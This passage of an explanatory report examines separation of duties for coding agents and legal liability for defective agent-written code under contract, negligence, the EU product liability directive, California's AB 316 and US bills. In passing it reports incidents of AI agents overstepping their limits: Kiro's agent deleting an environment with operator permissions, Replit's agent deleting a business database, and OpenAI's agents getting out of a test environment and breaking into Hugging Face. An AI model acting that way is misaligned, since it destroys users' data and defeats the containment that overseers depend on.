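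| Ivan directs the writing agent, and a colleague reviews and approves with help from an agent | No | Yes, if the colleague has time to think |

Having one person direct both agents therefore doesn't serve the purpose of separation of duties, even where it satisfies the wording of a rule. Giving another team control of the reviewing agent is an improvement, because Ivan can no longer change its instructions. But he could still resubmit the same change until it passes. If the reviewer accepts a given faulty change 45% of the time, and each attempt is independent, the chance of it passing at least once in three attempts is 1 − 0.55³, or about 83%. The other team should limit the number of attempts, or send a change to a person after a rejection.

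The separation also has to cover what agents can do outside a pull request. Requiring two people to approve Kiro's changes gave little protection once the agent could use an operator's permissions to delete an environment directly. The person who directs an agent shouldn't be able to give it new access to production without someone else's agreement.

A developer who works alone has no colleague to approve changes. They can still use a second agent to find defects, but should treat its review as a better test, not as independent approval. They could pay an outside engineer to review changes to payment code. For most other changes, a staged release that they can undo may be enough.

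## Legal liability for defective agent-written code

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm, so an engineer who is accountable to their company for a bug isn't necessarily liable for it. People who are harmed usually claim through contract, negligence or product liability. Careful human review can defeat a negligence claim but does little against a product liability claim.

Suppose a European company sells scheduling software to clinics, with a phone app that shows patients their appointments. An engineer asks an agent to remove duplicate bookings and clear out old attachments. The tests pass, and the engineer approves the change in 40 seconds. The new code treats two appointments with the same doctor in one week as duplicates and cancels the second without notifying anyone. A patient on a blood thinner misses a blood test, stays on too high a dose and suffers a serious bleed. The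 app also deletes a folder of family photos from her phone. The clinic loses €40,000 because the cancelled slots stay empty.

### Contract

A claimant in contract must show that the defendant broke a promise to them and caused a loss that both sides could have foreseen. A contract claim is the clinic's best option. If the software company promised that the system would keep confirmed bookings, the clinic doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. If the company promised only reasonable care, the 40-second approval becomes important evidence. If it promised that a qualified engineer would review every change, the approval may itself be a breach.

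The contract can also limit what the clinic recovers. Business software contracts commonly exclude lost revenue or cap the supplier's liability. If the cap is one year's fees and the clinic pays €12,000 a year, the clinic would bear at least €28,000 of its loss.

The patient may have no contract with the software company beyond the app's terms of use. If she pays for her own care, she has a contract with the clinic, but she would have to show that the clinic broke it.

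### Negligence

A negligence claim doesn't require a contract. The patient must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, was less careful than a reasonable person would have been, and thereby caused a kind of harm that courts compensate, most clearly physical injury. A company that sells software to clinics can foresee that a lost appointment might hurt somebody.

The other losses are harder to recover. Legal systems differ on whether digital photographs count as property. Courts in England and most American states rarely allow negligence claims for purely financial loss, which would exclude the clinic's €40,000.

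The patient could also sue the clinic if its staff noticed that she had missed the test and did nothing. She could in principle sue the engineer, but employers are normally liable for their employees' negligence and are more likely to have the money to pay damages. A freelance engineer is at greater risk, because a client isn't usually liable for a contractor's negligence in the same way.

A claim against the agent's maker would be difficult. The patient would have to show that the maker was careless in building the agent or describing what it could do, and that this carelessness caused her injury even though the software company had a chance to check the code.

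### Product liability

In product liability, the claimant must prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Strict product liability doesn't require proof that anyone was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) applies strict liability to software. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so we will assume the scheduling software first went on sale in January 2027.

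| Loss | Contract | Negligence | Directive 2024/2853 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's injury | Only if she has a contract with the defendant and the defendant broke it | Yes, if she proves carelessness | Yes, without proof of carelessness |
| Patient's photographs | Perhaps, under the app's terms | Uncertain | Yes, but there may be no loss if a free backup exists |
| Clinic's lost revenue | Yes, within the contract's limits | Usually not | No |

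Only natural persons (people, not companies) can claim compensation under the directive. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that isn't used for work. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination by themselves, though other laws may.

These limits exclude many ordinary software failures. Customers who lost credits through the email bug would have no claim under the directive, because they lost only money. The directive also wouldn't have covered the business database that Replit's agent deleted, even if the deletion had happened in Europe.

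### Whom the directive treats as a manufacturer

The directive treats software as a product whether it runs on a device or as an online service. Software developers, including providers of AI systems, count as manufacturers, so the patient can sue the software company. If the company is based outside the EU, she can also sue the importer or the company's authorised representative.

An employee who writes code also "develops" a product in the ordinary sense. But a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that it didn't place the product on the market or put it into service, and the employer takes those steps. An engineer who sells an app independently can't use this defence.

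It is less clear whether the agent's maker is liable. The directive's preamble excludes "the mere source code of software" from the definition of a product, treating it as information, so the code the agent returned is probably not a product of the agent's maker. The agent is also not a component of the scheduling software, unless the software uses it while running.

The patient would have to argue that the agent itself was a defective product and caused her injury. She doesn't need to have bought it. If she succeeded, the software company's failure to check the code wouldn't reduce the liability of the agent's maker, because the directive doesn't allow a third party's mistake to do so. But she would first have to persuade a court that people are entitled to expect a coding agent not to make this kind of error. The maker would reply that an agent's output needs checking before anyone uses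 it in a clinic. The directive's preamble weakens that reply somewhat, because a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

The clinic isn't a manufacturer if it only uses the software. But the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, so a clinic that had an agent write its own scheduling system could be strictly liable to its patients. It could also be liable if it had an agent substantially modify software it had bought. Unless product safety rules set their own test, a modification is substantial if it makes an unforeseen change to the product's performance, purpose or type and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

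Free and open-source software falls outside the directive if its developers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. If a company built a volunteer's date-handling library into its scheduling software, the company would be liable for a fault in the library, and under the directive it couldn't pass the patient's claim on to the volunteer.

### How a patient can prove a defect in code she has never seen

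A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The patient has to prove that the software is defective, but its code and history belong to the company, so the directive helps her in two ways.

If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. This could include the ticket, the agent's logs, the test results and the time of the approval, so a good audit trail could help either side. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

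She can also rely on presumptions, which the court accepts unless the company disproves them. The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Software that cancels a confirmed blood test without any request might well count as an obvious malfunction.

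If a claimant establishes a defect and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. According to the preamble, in a claim about an AI system, the claimant doesn't have to explain how the system works.

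The company has a few defences, such as proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. That defence would fail here, since a test with two appointments in one week would have exposed the bug. The company also can't avoid liability by showing that a later update introduced the bug, because it controlled the update. The patient's compensation might fall if she was partly at fault, for example by ignoring a call from the clinic about the missed test.

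A claimant normally has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. Her right to compensation usually ends ten years after the product went on the market.

### Older software and national laws

The outcome can depend on when the software went on the market. If the company had first sold it in 2024, the previous directive, from 1985, would normally still apply, even if the faulty update came out in 2027. A substantial modification would bring the software under the new rules, but most routine changes don't qualify.

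The new directive also doesn't apply directly, so each member state has to write it into national law by 9 December 2026. Inside Privacy, a blog from the law firm Covington, reported on 17 August that Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted their laws. Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden had published bills. Patients in a country that misses the deadline generally can't enforce the directive against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible.

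The national versions differ in places. Finland's draft leaves out the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Inside Privacy reports what nine other countries chose on this point, and all nine had kept the defence, some with exceptions. Denmark's draft lets courts order a company to compile existing information into a new document, but Finland's doesn't. Such an order could matter to a patient who needs a readable history of an agent's work instead of thousands of lines of logs.

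### Ordinary care in the United States

American product liability law varies by state, and it is often unclear whether it covers software. *New legislation would apply product liability principles to AI* (McCarty, 2026) notes that software supplied as an online service has typically been less exposed to liability than physical products. If the clinic were in California, the patient would therefore probably rely heavily on negligence.

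Under California's general rule, people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill" (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 316 (Krell)*, 2025). The rule doesn't specify how long an engineer should spend reviewing an agent's change. A court could consider expert evidence, the company's own policies and what similar companies do. But common practice isn't a complete defence. In a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios, an American appeals court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A company that approves changes without reading them could therefore be liable even if many of its competitors do the same.

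Courts can judge whether a precaution was reasonable by comparing its cost with the probability and size of the harm, as Judge Learned Hand did in a 1947 case about a barge. The cost rule for code review is similar. Suppose a change to the scheduling software has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a defect that causes $200,000 of harm, and a careful reviewer would catch half of such defects. A review is then worth $100 on average. If it costs $50, skipping it looks unreasonable. Courts don't apply this as a strict formula, but a company would find it hard to defend saving $50 by exposing patients to twice as much expected harm.

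Even then, the patient must prove that the carelessness caused her injury, generally by showing that it more likely than not did. If experts agreed that a careful reviewer would have had only a 40% chance of noticing this bug, she would probably lose on that argument, however hasty the approval was. She would do better to argue that the company should have tested the code with two appointments in the same week, because that test would certainly have failed.

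### California's AB 316

Under California's AB 316, a company cannot avoid liability by arguing that the agent wrote the harmful code on its own. The governor approved the law on 13 October 2025. According to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The law applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm. They can't argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to the enacted text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The law covers the agent's maker, the software company that used the agent and, if the patient sues the engineer, the engineer.

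AB 316 doesn't make any of them automatically liable. The patient still has to prove every part of her claim. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm, or present evidence that somebody else was partly at fault. For instance, the software company could say that the clinic should have called the patient, or that the agent's maker had hidden a known fault.

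Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had feared that the original bill would exclude such evidence. The Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316* analysis.

AB 316 may change the outcome of few cases. The committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded by arguing that an AI was responsible for its own actions. Its main example was Air Canada, which made this argument to a Canadian tribunal after its website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. The law mainly saves claimants in California from having to fight the same argument in court.

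### What human review changes in law

In a negligence claim, a record of careful review helps the defendant. If the engineer had spent half an hour on the change, tested several appointment patterns and written down the results, the company could argue that it took reasonable care even though it missed the bug. The patient might then receive nothing from the company. A log showing a 40-second approval would help the patient, especially if the same engineer had approved dozens of other changes that day.

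Under strict product liability, a company has to pay for an injury caused by its defective product even if engineers reviewed every line of the code. Review helps the company only if reviewers find the defect before release, or if the review produces evidence that the product wasn't defective or didn't cause the harm.

Suppose one in 10,000 of a company's code changes injures somebody, at an average cost of €500,000. Each change then causes €50 of harm on average. Suppose also that a €20 review would prevent half of that harm, or €25.

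| What the company does | Company's average cost per change in negligence | Company's average cost per change in strict liability | Average harm per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the review | €50, if courts consider this careless | €50 | €50 |
| Does the review | €20, if courts consider this careful enough | €45 | €25 |

Both rules give the company a reason to do the review, but they differ in who bears the remaining €25 of harm. Under negligence, the injured people bear it. Under strict liability, the company pays, so it also has a reason to look for cheaper or better checks, such as a test or a staged release. The example assumes that every injured person sues and wins whenever the rules allow, but many wouldn't.

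An engineer's sign-off doesn't transfer the company's liability to the engineer, so the patient can still sue the company. The sign-off can make the engineer accountable inside the organisation and provide evidence of what they knew.

### Agent makers' terms and indemnities

A software company that has to compensate the patient may want to recover part of the cost from the agent's maker. Whether it can depends largely on the contract between them. The maker may disclaim any promise that the output is correct, make the customer responsible for checking it, and cap its own liability. Suppose the company pays the patient €300,000, spends €30,000 a year on the agent, and has agreed to a cap of one year's fees. Even if its contract claim against the maker succeeded, the company would still bear at least €270,000 of the compensation.

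An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from certain claims. In 2023, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced indemnities for business customers against claims that AI output infringed copyright. An indemnity limited to copyright wouldn't help a company whose agent-written code had injured a patient. Before relying on an indemnity, a company should check which claims it covers, whether a cap applies, and what the company must do to stay covered.

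The European Union's directive prevents a manufacturer from using a contract to limit what it owes the injured person. The software company couldn't rely on a disclaimer in its app against the patient's claim under the directive, and neither could the agent's maker if the agent were defective. Businesses can still agree by contract which of them finally bears the cost. The directive allows a larger manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product to agree not to seek reimbursement from that company.

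### Proposals in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) comes closest to the European approach. Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025, and wtfvote.us' bill tracker page, *AI LEAD Act*, lists its referral to the Judiciary Committee as the latest recorded action. The bill would make developers of AI systems strictly liable for harm from unreasonably dangerous defects, even if they had taken "all possible care". It would also ban contract terms that unreasonably limit liability for harm from these systems.

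Coding agents would almost certainly count as AI systems under the bill. The clinic's scheduling software might count too, because the definition includes software that uses "other algorithmic or computational methods" to help people make decisions. If so, the patient could sue the software company as its developer. The company probably wouldn't be liable merely for using the coding agent as the agent's maker intended, but the patient could sue the company in the maker's place if the maker were insolvent or beyond the court's reach.

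The bill's definition of harm includes financial injury, which the European directive leaves out. But only individuals, groups of individuals and government attorneys general could sue, so a clinic that is a company apparently couldn't claim its lost revenue for itself.

Other recent proposals have less to do with defective code. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill in October 2026 that would make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. The bill would amend the main federal law against computer hacking, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report. A developer could be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack. That might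 cover an agent that broke into another company's system during a coding task, but not one that wrote a faulty scheduling rule.

Senate negotiators were also discussing a "duty of care" in September. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could ask AI developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. As described, this would let the government supervise developers, which is different from giving an injured patient a right to compensation. 凤凰网科技's *美参议院酝酿AI监管立法* (2026), a Chinese summary of Reuters reporting, adds that President Trump hinted he wouldn't sign new AI rules because existing powers were enough.

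Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act in October. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The patient is a third party to the agreement between the software company and the agent's maker, so such a law might help her with her hardest claim under existing rules.

EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that Democrats were preparing further liability bills after winning both chambers in the November elections. They take control in January 2027, but the bills would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

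### Where the EU AI Act requires human oversight

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Their makers must design them so that people can understand their limits, notice problems and override or stop them, and organisations that use them must assign this oversight to competent people. The duty depends on what a system does, so ordinary scheduling software doesn't become a high-risk AI system just because an agent wrote part of it. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include general-purpose coding.

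The duty would apply if the clinic's software used AI to decide which emergency patients to treat first, because emergency triage is on the list. It can also apply to AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as some medical devices. Even then, the duty requires people to oversee the AI system while it is in use, but doesn't require an engineer to read every line of its code.

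The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. For AI in regulated products, they begin on 2 August 2028. Once they apply, they could also affect compensation. If a triage system lacked a required way for staff to override it and a patient was injured as a result, a court could presume that the system was defective under the product liability directive.

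### The October 2026 dispute over new EU rules

On 22 October 2026, members of the European Parliament disagreed about whether the EU needs a separate law on AI liability. The European Commission proposed one in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The proposal would have made fault-based claims easier to bring by giving claimants access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, letting courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output.

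In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the proposal's withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring it back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people would hold the manufacturer liable. She wants a law that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the package that delayed parts of the AI Act, replied that the Act already gives Europe a full set of rules.

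The new product liability directive already does much of what van Sparrentak called for with the comparison, since it makes an AI provider liable for injuries from a defective product in the same way as a charger's manufacturer. But it wouldn't help the clinic recover its revenue, and it wouldn't help a customer who lost only money. It also generally doesn't apply before a product is on the market or in use, so it may not cover harm that an agent causes during testing. That summer, OpenAI's agents had gotten out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

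Kokalari's argument has a different weakness, which is that the AI Act's safety duties and the fines authorities can impose don't pay a patient's medical bills. Her case against another liability law is stronger where the product liability directive already provides compensation, or where businesses can divide the risk by contract. A revived version of the 2022 proposal would matter most to people whose losses the directive doesn't cover and who can't get the evidence to prove fault.
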